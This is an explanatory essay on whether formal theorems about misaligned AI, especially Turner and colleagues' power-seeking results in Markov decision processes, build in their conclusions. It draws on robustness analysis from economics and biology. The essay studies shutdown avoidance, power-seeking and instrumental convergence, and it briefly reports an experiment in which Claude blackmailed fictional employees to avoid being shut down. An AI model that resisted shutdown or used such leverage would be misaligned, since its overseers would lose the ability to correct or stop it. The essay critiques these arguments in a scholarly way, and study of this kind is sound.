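# Do formal models of AI misalignment build in their conclusions?

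## Formal models of misalignment and the charge against them

In AI safety research, an artificial agent is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what people intended or would want. A formal model of misalignment is a mathematical description of such an agent and its environment that researchers use to prove results about what the agent will do. Researchers have published such proofs since about 2015. Some concern agents that gather power or avoid shutdown whatever their goals. Others concern agents that tamper with the source of their own reward or mislead the people who oversee them.

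Critics mostly attack the premises rather than the proofs. They argue that the modellers chose assumptions that more or less guaranteed the alarming conclusion, so we learn little from the theorems about the systems that companies build. Much depends on the degree of misalignment. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. The theorems interest people because they seem relevant to more serious cases.

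### An agent, a room and an off switch

An agent stands in a corridor. It can walk into a room or press a switch that turns it off for good. Inside the room, it can settle permanently at a desk or at a window. Each situation the agent can be in (in the corridor, just inside the door, at the desk, at the window, off) is a state, and each move open to it is an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "enter, then take the desk". The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so this example is a Markov decision process, or MDP. MDPs are the standard setting for the theory of reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that it scores higher.

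A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. Suppose the reward is 3 for being at the desk, 2 for being off, 1 for being at the window, and 0 for being in the corridor or doorway. An optimal policy maximizes expected reward, which here means entering and taking the desk.

A utility function is also a set of numbers, but they represent the agent's own preferences. These can differ from what the designers reward. Designers might reward the desk throughout training and end up with an agent that prefers the window. To maximise expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Let the utilities be 3, 2 and 1 as before, and suppose somebody else sometimes occupies the desk, leaving the agent only the window. If the desk is free three times in four, entering is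 worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, against 2 for the switch, and the agent goes in. If the desk is free one time in four, entering is worth 1.5, and an agent with the same preferences turns itself off.

That agent could not see from the corridor whether the desk was free. It acted under partial observability, meaning that it saw only part of its environment's state. Full observability is the assumption that a party sees the whole state. These terms also apply to parties other than the agent. For example, an overseer in the corridor may see that the door is shut but not know where in the room the agent is sitting.

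A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. If the agent's final goal is to sit at the desk, getting through the door is an instrumental goal. An agent whose final goal is to sit at the window would also need to get through the door. Only an agent whose final goal is to be switched off would not need to.

We can prove a very small theorem in this setting if we assume that the desk is always free, that the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the desk, the window and the off state in any of the six orders, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. In four of the six orders, the reward of 3 is in the room, so the agent enters. Under these assumptions, then, most ways of assigning the rewards lead the agent to avoid the off switch. The best-known power-seeking theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues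 published in 2021, is a far more general result of the same kind.

The result is true but conditional. It gives no reason to expect trouble from an agent whose designers always put the 3 on the off switch. It also depends on how the modeller drew the room. If the room has one resting place instead of two, there are only two places to rank, and the agent enters in half the cases. The extra resting place is therefore an assumption that the result requires.

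### The informal theses and the wish for proofs

The theorems formalise an older argument, usually called instrumental convergence. Its main sources are Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In Bostrom's version, certain means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

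Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates for instrumental goals. One is self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals. Another is protecting one's current final goals. A machine that maximises paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from converting it into one that minimises them, because the conversion would probably lead to fewer paperclips. The others are acquiring resources, gathering information, improving oneself and keeping options open. Power as such plays little explicit part in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, and later writers grouped the candidates under that heading. One of them, Joseph Carlsmith, wrote in 2022 that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If so, the claim is hard to deny, but it is unclear how much anyone could learn from a proof of it.

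Bostrom added a second claim, the orthogonality thesis: almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. If so, a machine could be extremely intelligent and still not work out what is worth wanting. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that Bostrom's argument for the thesis treats intelligence as skill in finding means to given ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), whose criticism they discuss, accept the thesis for that kind of intelligence. They reject it for a richer kind that includes reflecting on one's goals and revising them, and they hold that only a machine with the richer kind would threaten humanity. Bales and his co-authors are unconvinced, since many people in history have combined general intelligence with dangerous aims. Still, even the informal debate depended heavily on how one side had defined intelligence at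 the start.

Neither thesis is a prediction of disaster. Tarsney lists two further premises that the argument needs. The first is that before deployment it is hard to be very confident that training has removed an agent's default tendencies, and the second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would endanger humanity. Thorstad finds a gap earlier in the argument, in Bostrom's own formulation, because agents do not necessarily pursue a means just because it would improve their chances of reaching a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

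One reason researchers wanted theorems here is an accusation that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2015. According to Bales and colleagues, Goertzel suggested that instrumental convergence seems plausible only because people tend to read human motives into machines. Ambitious people want money and influence whatever else they want, and it is easy to picture a clever machine doing the same. A proof is a good answer to this suspicion. The count of four orders in six depends only on where the highest number lies, not on ambition or fear of death.

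Thorstad's broader account of the motive is that theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. His chronology is a little loose, since the informal versions he examines date from 2021 and later, while Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had a formal model by 2015, the year of Goertzel's objection. But it is easy to find theorists who wanted something firmer than a plausible story. Tarsney, for example, presents his framework as more precise than Omohundro's and Bostrom's discussions and more general than earlier theorems.

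The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, for example, divides the universe into regions, each with its own possible states. A superintelligent agent moves resources among the regions over a finite number of time steps, and it values the universe as the sum of the values it places on each region. According to Thorstad's (2024) summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the agent will not mind draining resources from a region to which it is indifferent, and will strictly prefer to do so if it expects to gain more utility by using them elsewhere. This would be bad for anyone living in that region. But the result assumes that the agent is indifferent to the region, and a sceptic will ask why a real system should be indifferent to a region with people in it.

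### The charge

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises five objections to the theorems. One is that the theorists assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. Turner and colleagues show that a desirable reward function has many undesirable rearrangements, but the relevant question is which function human designers would end up with. Choosing a good one may be difficult, Thorstad writes, "but this must be argued for, not assumed". He adds that it is "hard to prove something from nothing". In a section of the 2026 version headed "Nothing from nothing", he discusses a result of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow and concludes that worrying power-seeking will follow only from more substantive assumptions about the agents, including how they learn and the environments in which developers train them.

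Dario Amodei makes a similar complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. One position he discusses is that training will inevitably lead powerful systems to seek power or deceive people. In the usual argument for it, as he describes it, developers train a model on a great variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model generalises that lesson and then applies it to the real world, at the expense of humans.

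Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that "masks many hidden assumptions" and says its proponents mistake it for definitive proof. One such assumption, he says, is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by reasoning cleanly from ends to means. He cites research at Anthropic against this assumption. He says that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the human writing developers first train them on, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. Later training can also, he says, teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from its ends alone.

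Amodei has seen far more of these systems than most of the theorists, but he also runs a company that sells them and relies on that company's own research. He takes the risk seriously. He reports a laboratory experiment in which Claude learned it would be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and he adds that models from other major developers often did the same. But he rejects the idea that one can show misalignment to be inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks it is reason enough for concern that AI models are unpredictable and that some of their strange behaviour will be both persistent and destructive.

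A defender of the older argument can reply that the incentive to gain power is a fact about the world, not about a machine's psychology. Two of the three resting places are behind the door, whatever kind of agent is in the corridor. This reply seems right, but it shows only that power would be useful. It doesn't show that a particular agent will act on that incentive, which is the gap Thorstad found in Bostrom's formulation.

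Amodei is criticizing the informal argument, and only part of his complaint applies to theorems. The charge of vagueness does not, because a proof requires defined terms. The charge of hidden assumptions applies in a weaker form. A theorem's assumptions are stated explicitly, but a modeller can also decide a good deal when setting up the model, for example by counting the desk and the window as two places and being off as one. A reader who knows only the headline result will miss these choices. A theorem is definitive proof, but of an if-then statement, so it is a mistake to assert the conclusion without checking that the conditions hold.

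The complaint about a single coherent goal applies fully to any model in which the agent has one reward function and follows an optimal policy for it. Amodei's doubt about predicting from first principles what training will produce also applies fully to any model that leaves training out. Turner and colleagues' model leaves it out, as Thorstad observes.

Critics are most suspicious of three assumptions. The first is that an agent's goal is fixed. Many of the models start with an agent that already has its goal and keeps it, whereas real systems are trained, and training can instil a goal that nobody chose. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up even where there were no monsters.

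The assumption of full observability is suspect because real agents and their overseers usually see only part of the environment. It matters a great deal for results about deception, since an agent cannot mislead an overseer about the state of the environment if the overseer sees all of it.

The assumption of coherent utilities is that a single utility function can represent an agent's preferences, and that the agent maximises the function's expected value. An agent that preferred the desk to the off switch, the off switch to the window, and the window to the desk would have no utility function, because the desk's utility would have to be higher than itself. Tarsney, who adopts the assumption for his own proofs, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". Some writers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will come to satisfy it, because agents that do not are open to sure losses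 that optimisation would eliminate, but Tarsney is sceptical of these arguments.

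## When a theorem builds in its conclusion

These theorems assume fixed goals, full observability and coherent utilities. That their conclusions follow from these premises is no objection, because the same is true of every valid deduction. John Stuart Mill made this a complaint about deduction in general in *A System of Logic* (1843). He discussed the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. Mill objected that nobody can be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that Socrates is, so the argument, taken as a proof, begs the question. If critics of the misalignment theorems meant only this, their objection would apply equally to Euclid's proofs.

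The usual reply to Mill is that people do not see everything their assumptions imply. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with a model of predators and prey in the sea. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey population changes at the rate αx − βxy, because prey breed at the rate α and predators eat some of them when the two meet. The predator population changes at the rate −γy + δxy, because predators die off without food and multiply when they eat. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of γ/δ for the prey and α/β for the predators. Fishing that removes both kinds at the same rate ε lowers α to α − ε and raises γ to γ + ε. If α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, fishing at a rate of 0.2 raises the average number of prey from 50 to 70 and lowers the average number of predators from 10 to 8.

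So fishing that catches both predators and prey leaves more prey, and a pause in fishing favours the predators. Biologists call this the Volterra principle, after Vito Volterra, who wanted to explain why predators had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War. Anyone who accepted the two equations was committed to the principle, but hardly anyone would have guessed it. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, thinks it plausible that Volterra's contemporaries had little confidence in this kind of explanation before he derived it. Human modellers can learn a good deal from a theorem because they are not logically omniscient, meaning they don't know every consequence of what they believe.

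How people come to believe the premises also matters. Mill's syllogism is a poor proof that Socrates is mortal for somebody whose evidence that all men are mortal includes Socrates's death. But a biologist can learn that predators eat prey without knowing anything about the effects of fishing. Likewise, somebody might have reason to think that an agent maximises expected utility before forming any view on whether it will resist being turned off.

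The charge against the theorems must therefore be more specific. A critic may mean that the argument is circular, that its terms have misleading names, that the modeller chose the assumptions to get the result, or that the result holds only because of a false simplification. A critic needs different evidence to show each of these faults.

### Circular arguments and loaded names

An argument is circular if its conclusion is one of its premises or follows from a definition alone. Suppose a theorist defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and then proves that power is useful for achieving many different goals. Once we replace the word "power" with its definition, there is nothing left to prove. We can test other theorems for circularity in the same way, by replacing the defined terms with their definitions and checking whether anything remains to be proved. Carlsmith's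 remark that power is useful "almost by definition" is a reason to apply this test to theorems about power, and one power-seeking theorem of 2019 was partly tautological. The Volterra principle easily passes the test, since fishing is not part of any definition of prey or predator.

A theorem can pass that test and still mislead through its vocabulary. In a 1976 memo, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", a habit he called "a major source of simple-mindedness in AI programs". Naming a loop UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything. McDermott suggested renaming it with an empty label such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands.

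Alexander Turner, whose best-known theorem concerns a quantity called POWER, quotes the memo in *Dreams of AI alignment: The danger of suggestive names* (2024). He considers the memo very relevant to the intellectual problems of the AI risk community.

We can try McDermott's remedy on the corridor theorem, in which four of the six reward orders lead the agent through the door and away from the off switch. If we rename the desk and the window "off" and "unplugged", and the off state "running", the numbers and the proof stay the same, but the theorem now appears to show that most reward functions lead an agent to seek its own shutdown.

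The original names may still be right. A defender can argue that a working machine really does have more futures open to it than a machine that is off, so it made sense to put two places on one side and one on the other. But that claim about the world needs its own support. To show that a name such as "power" or "deception" is loaded, a critic should find a case that satisfies the formal definition but that nobody would ordinarily call by that name. People who read only the abstract will take the term in its ordinary sense, even though specialists who use it every day may well stop noticing that sense.

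### Selected assumptions and artefacts

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, uses the word "chameleon" in *Chameleons* (2020) for a model whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to the economy without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how such a model can come to influence policy. A theorist begins with a "bookshelf model", whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers dismiss them at once. The theorist may only want to explore what the assumptions imply. Later, other people report the result without the assumptions. When a sceptic raises the assumptions again, somebody replies that one should not judge a model by its assumptions. Pfleiderer thinks this reply is a mistake.

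Foss also quotes Pfleiderer's phrase "theoretical cherry picking". In ordinary cherry picking, a researcher reports only the data that support a view, and a theorist can do much the same with assumptions. The corridor with two places behind the door is about as natural to draw as the corridor with one. Only the first gives the result that most reward assignments lead the agent away from the switch, so an author who wanted an alarming theorem would publish that one.

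It is hard to tell from a published proof whether its premises were selected to give the result, because the proof is equally valid either way. Better evidence would be early drafts with other assumptions and other results, or a set of similar, equally plausible models in which the result fails. Such evidence would not refute the theorem, but it would weaken the inference from the theorem's existence to conclusions about real agents. If, whatever real agents were like, theorists would have found some model in which agents seek power, then the existence of such a model is not evidence about real agents.

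To call a theorem's conclusion an artefact of its assumptions is to criticise the result itself. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is a useful critic here because, as she recalls in *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2009), she had long thought it unfair to criticise economists for unrealistic assumptions. Galileo rolled balls down very smooth planes, although most surfaces are rough, because friction would have hidden the effect of gravity. An economist who assumes away all but one influence on prices can claim to be doing something similar on paper.

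But modellers also make false assumptions that isolate nothing, because they cannot do the mathematics without them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, call these tractability assumptions and reserve Cartwright's term "Galilean" for assumptions that remove a disturbing factor. They also report her complaint that economists rarely check tractability assumptions, even though these most need checking. A result that depends on one may be only a product of mathematical convenience.

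To show that a result is an artefact of an assumption, a critic has to establish both that the result needs the assumption and that the assumption is false in the case at hand. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, discuss an example from auction theory. Economists proved that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue under certain conditions, one of which is that the bidders' valuations are independent. Without that condition, the equality no longer holds. Companies bidding for an oil field are all estimating the same quantity of oil, so their valuations are not independent. A government that relied on the theorem when selling the field could therefore choose the wrong auction.

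### What an unrealistic assumption can mean

Milton Friedman defended economics by saying "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption claims that some factor has hardly any effect on what the theorist is studying. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the early steps of developing a theory.

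The same words can express any of the three kinds of assumption. The corridor theorem assumes that the desk is always free. As a negligibility assumption, this means that the desk may sometimes be occupied, but this makes no difference to the result. As a domain assumption, it restricts the theorem to rooms with a reserved desk. As a heuristic assumption, it gives us an easy first case, and we should expect a later version in which the desk is sometimes occupied.

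If the desk turns out to be occupied, the consequence depends on the kind of assumption. If it was about negligibility, we have to find out whether occupation changes the result, and if it does, the theorist was wrong. If it was about the domain, the theorem is still true but does not apply to this room. If it was heuristic, the theorist has some work to do. A theorist can easily switch between these meanings, for example by claiming a result about agents in general and then, when somebody points out a false assumption, saying that the result was only ever about agents that satisfy it. This is legitimate as long as the theorist also withdraws the general claim.

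### Changing the assumptions

A modeller can test whether an assumption is negligible by changing it and trying to prove the result again. Kuorikoski and colleagues call this robustness analysis and argue that much of theoretical economics consists of it. They trace the method to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The modeller keeps the substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest, and replaces the tractability assumptions with others that may be just as false. If the result still follows, it probably did not depend on the particular false assumptions in the first version.

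The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. If the desk is always free, the agent still enters in four of the six orders when any three different numbers replace the rewards 1, 2 and 3. If the rewards stay at 1, 2 and 3 but the desk is free only some of the time, as in the earlier expected-utility example, the count is still four as long as the desk is free more than half the time. If it is free less than half the time, an agent with rewards of 3 for the desk, 2 for the off state and 1 for the window prefers the switch, so the count falls to three of the six, which is no longer most.

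If both assumptions change together, so that the desk is sometimes occupied and the rewards are 10, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, the same agent enters if the desk is free more than one time in nine. The spacing of the rewards made no difference while the desk was always free, but it matters once the desk is sometimes occupied. A modeller who varied one assumption at a time could have missed this.

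Kuorikoski and colleagues work through a much larger case. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman published a model of why industry crowds into one region. Firms in the model benefit from producing on a large scale, goods cost something to transport, and only some workers can move. Krugman found that industry concentrates when economies of scale are high, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. To avoid modeling a transport industry, he assumed that part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting with a linear transport cost and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and the main results held. The new assumptions were unrealistic in a different way, though not obviously more realistic overall. This suggests that the result depends on goods being costly to transport and not on their melting.

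The result did change when economists added a cost for transporting farm goods, which Krugman had left out. They found that industry could stay dispersed if that cost was high. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this to show that farm transport affects where firms settle, and do not count it as a defect of the model. In general, they say, when a result does not survive a change in assumptions, a convenient falsehood may have been driving it, or the failure may point to a real cause. The modeller has to judge which, partly by asking whether the assumption represents anything outside the model.

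### What robustness cannot show

In *Buyer beware* (2011), the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova think that others have greatly exaggerated the power of this method. In their view, it can discover hypotheses but not confirm them. They point out that some false assumptions always remain, however many the modeller replaces. One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how tree species succeed one another in a forest. Horn tested the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one, but his other false assumptions remained.

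*Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) poses a dilemma for a modeller who replaces a worrying idealisation with another assumption and gets the same result. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have used it alone and did not need robustness analysis. If it is also an idealisation, there is still reason to worry.

This seems too strict, and Odenbaugh later softens it. If someone is worried about one particular idealisation, a model without it can address that worry even if it contains others. Someone who objects to all idealisation would have to give up the scientific study of complex systems. Kuorikoski and colleagues similarly reply that every model contains falsehoods, and that a model of gravitation with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant still represents gravity. They claim only that confidence should rise gradually as modellers show that more of the doubtful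 assumptions are unnecessary.

Lehtinen tries to say when modellers should become more confident that a result needs a particular component. They should if they derive the result from a new combination of assumptions that includes the component. If they derive it without the component, they should become less confident or drop the idea. For example, biologists first derived the Volterra principle on the assumption that prey cannot hide. They later derived it for prey that can, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether prey can hide, and there is a stronger case that the mutual dependence of predators and prey explains the principle.

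Brian McLoone, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 2025 that arguments of this kind treat logical truths as if they were evidence. This is close to Mill's complaint, restated in terms of probability. Lehtinen answers that the rules are meant for people who don't know everything that follows from their assumptions. This answer works only because the claim is modest. The modellers have learned what their result depends on, but they still need observations to find out whether that result is true of any actual fish.

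A more serious objection is that varied models often share the doubtful assumption. Orzack and Sober suggested in 1993 that models might agree because of something they have in common rather than something about the world. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, thinks this happened with models of evolution. Many different models led to the same conclusion, that natural selection between groups has no effect, but they all shared an implicit bias towards explaining everything at a lower level. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova suspect that many theorems are robust for this sort of reason. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly share the concern, and accept that no amount of robustness analysis will help a field that never questions its core assumptions.

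The misalignment theorems are open to this objection. Proving that agents seek power in a hundred different environments would not test the assumption that agents maximise a utility function if every proof started from that assumption.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also fear that modellers cherry-pick variations that protect a favoured theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They had noted earlier that economists can get into the most prestigious journals by showing that a result fails without an assumption such as rationality. How well this incentive protects a field depends on how many rivals there are. In AI safety, outsiders such as Thorstad have done some of the work of testing whether results are fragile.

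### Questions to put to a theorem

To judge a particular theorem, we need to know which of its assumptions are essential, meaning that the result fails in the model without them, and whether those assumptions are true of the systems people worry about. We also need to compare the result with what people say it shows, since people can take a sound theorem about a narrow class of agents to apply much more broadly.

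The corridor theorem depends on the second place behind the door, which may correspond to something real if a running machine does have more outcomes open to it than one that has been shut down. The theorem doesn't depend on the exact rewards, provided that the desk is always free. But the claim that most AI systems will resist shutdown goes well beyond the theorem, because developers don't pick among the reward orders at random.

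## Power-seeking in Markov decision processes

The corridor theorem is a toy version of the main result of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli. They changed the paper a great deal between the first version in December 2019 and the final one in 2021, and people who cite it usually mean the 2021 theorems.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" examines whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, or whether people who expect this are only reading human motives into machines. It treats optimal policies as a reasonable formal model of such agents. The analysis starts with an MDP that has finitely many states and actions, possibly random transitions, and no rewards. It then varies the rewards and looks for what the optimal policies have in common.

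### Options and POWER

In the paper's running example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with a lower and an upper spot. The agent can stay in the lower spot indefinitely, but if it moves to the upper spot, it must step back down immediately. The room on the right is the same except that the agent can stay in either spot. The agent cannot return to the junction from either room.

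A visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. A visit t steps from now counts as γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one spot forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to it. An agent that starts in the lower left spot and alternates between it and the upper one makes about 5.26 discounted visits to the lower spot and 4.74 to the upper one, again 10 in total. To find the value of a policy, we multiply the discounted visits to each state by its reward and add up the results.

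The paper formalizes the agent's options in a state as the set of visit distributions available from that state. The shutdown state has one. The lower left spot has two, because the agent can stay or alternate. The lower right spot has three, because the agent can stay, alternate, or move up and stay there. Alternating in the right room is never the only best option, since an agent that prefers one spot does better by staying in it. The theorems can therefore ignore this option.

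Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R, then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The definition of power subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step, so that power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

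Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One such reward is 1/2 on average, and the larger of two is 2/3 on average. In the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. From the lower right spot it can spend every later step in the better of two spots, so POWER is 2/3. From the lower left spot, it can be in the better of two spots after one step, where the average reward is 2/3. After two steps it must be in the lower spot, where the average is 1/2, and the two cases continue to alternate. With discounting, POWER for the lower left spot is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.50 for shutdown, about 0.59 for the left spot and 0.67 for the right.

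POWER assumes that the agent will find the best policy, however hard that is, and this assumption can change how states rank. According to an appendix to the paper, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. The appendix also describes an environment where an agent can easily reach two resting places from one state. From another state it can reach three, but two of those each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). For a patient agent with random rewards like those above, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that has not found the rare actions can reach only one resting place from the second state, worth 1/2 on average, so for that agent the first state is better.

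### What "most reward functions" means

The ranking also depends on which rewards we average over. If the only reward function assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that would hold for any distribution of rewards, which they obtained by counting permuted variants.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and reassigning those numbers among the states in every possible way gives a set of variants. Going right "tends to be optimal" compared with going left if, for every reward function, at least as many variants make going right optimal and going left not optimal as do the reverse. The paper extends this comparison to probability distributions over reward functions by permuting them in the same way.

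The proof that right cannot lose this vote uses a symmetry. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the two rooms' rewards, spot for spot, makes right strictly better than left. After the swap, the right room is worth at least as much as the left room was before, because the agent can do there whatever it could do in the left room, for the same reward. The left room is now worth no more than the right room was before, because it offers no option that the right room lacks. Swapping never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every vote for left is matched by a separate vote for right.

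This shows that at least as many variants favour right as left, but the numbers can be equal. The example has eight states: the junction, shutdown, and an entrance and two spots in each room. A reward function that puts a 1 on one state and a 0 on the other seven has eight variants, of which three favour left, three favour right and two favour neither. Other reward functions have extra variants that favour right. For example, if the reward function puts a 1 on each of the two upper spots, the agent does better on the right, where it can stay in the upper spot. Swapping the rooms gives back the same reward function, so there is no corresponding variant that favours left. The stronger form of the result is only that, for at least one starting reward function, more variants favour right than left. "Most" therefore has a weaker meaning in this paper than in ordinary English.

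The count also weights every variant equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some variants may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

The symmetry argument works at any discount rate, but it needs an exact copy of one set of options inside the other, including the timing, and few environments contain one. A more widely applicable result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which depends only on the state where they come to rest or the states they end up cycling through. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and the two sets don't overlap with the remaining outcomes, then most variants favour ending up in the larger set. It follows that most variants favour ending up somewhere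 other than any given resting place, provided that there are at least two others. Most variants therefore favour staying out of a shutdown state, because an agent that enters one can never reach another resting place.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with Pac-Man, without the usual scoring. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a game-over screen, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour not going left. But the game-over screen shows the final position, so dying in another part of the maze counts as a different state. Many of the outcomes the player keeps open by avoiding this ghost are other deaths. The corollary therefore implies that most reward functions favour not dying here and now, which is a much weaker result than favouring survival.

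### The 2019 correction

The first version of the paper based its conclusion on POWER itself. In December 2019, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how Turner had interpreted the paper's last theorem, and Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

The POWER of a state can be divided into contributions from the different paths that could be optimal. A path's contribution is the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by its average reward when it is. According to the theorem, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to contain the optimal path. This is easy to see if each path leads to its own resting place and the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The best path's reward then averages between 1/2 and 1, so a path's contribution is between half the probability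 that it is optimal and the full probability.

Nobody can calculate the contributions without already knowing the probabilities we are supposed to learn from them. Turner admitted that the relationship was "a bit tautological", because both sides depended on the same variable. He knew of no mistakes in the proofs, but the theorem did not support the interpretation that agents seek out powerful states.

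Shah also suggested a story that shows why agents do not always seek power. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school you can still go to college. Suppose the three careers are equally likely to be the most rewarding and you would rather start sooner than later. Two times out of three the best career requires college, so you go straight there, even though trade school would give you more power because it leaves all three careers open and college leaves only two.

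An appendix to the final paper gives numbers for an environment with this structure. POWER is 3/4 after the move that corresponds to trade school and 2/3 after the move that corresponds to college. These are the averages of the largest of three and of two random rewards, respectively. The trade school move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the college move with probability 2/3. The appendix uses the example to show that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. The claim that they seek it is therefore not circular, since it is false in this environment.

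In the final version, Turner and colleagues derive both what agents will do and how much POWER states have from the structure of the environment, instead of inferring the first from the second. Suppose the agent is at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Under most variants, the action with the larger set is optimal, and under most variants it also has more POWER. The argument now depends on the added assumption that the agent is at a fork. The college example shows that the result can fail without this assumption, since trade school can lead to college and the two sets of outcomes are therefore not separate.

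### One shutdown state or nine

These theorems count outcomes, so their conclusions depend on how many outcomes are classed as shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can settle in one of three resting states or in a single shutdown state. If we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. Now suppose we split shutdown into nine states, all available from the start and each with its own independently drawn reward, without changing what shutdown does to the machine. The best of the twelve states is then a shutdown state with probability 9/12, so the agent will usually choose to be shut down.

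The number of states changes the probability only because their rewards are independent. If the nine shutdown states always share the same reward, they behave like one state and the probability goes back to 1/4.

Thorstad turns this into a dilemma by replacing the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The states represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so the paper's theorem implies that most variants favour entering it. Three dream states are enough if the agent can also stay in each.

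A defender of the theorem might accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad replies that we could then easily remove the threat by teaching artificial agents about Dreamland. The defender might instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument the theorem relies on. If a large network of dream states is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

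Turner had discussed a similar worry in an earlier post, *MDPs are not subjective*. Several people had told him that the results depended on a modeller's choices. A modeller could say, for example, that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost leads to 5 googolplex different states that merely look alike to us. Turner writes that he once accepted this objection but now thinks it is wrong. He argues that a policy takes in observations and puts out actions, and once engineers have decided how to encode both, the encodings and the way the environment works determine the state graph. The claim about 5 googolplex states is therefore a claim about a particular encoding. Turner calls it "both falsifiable and false", though he agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

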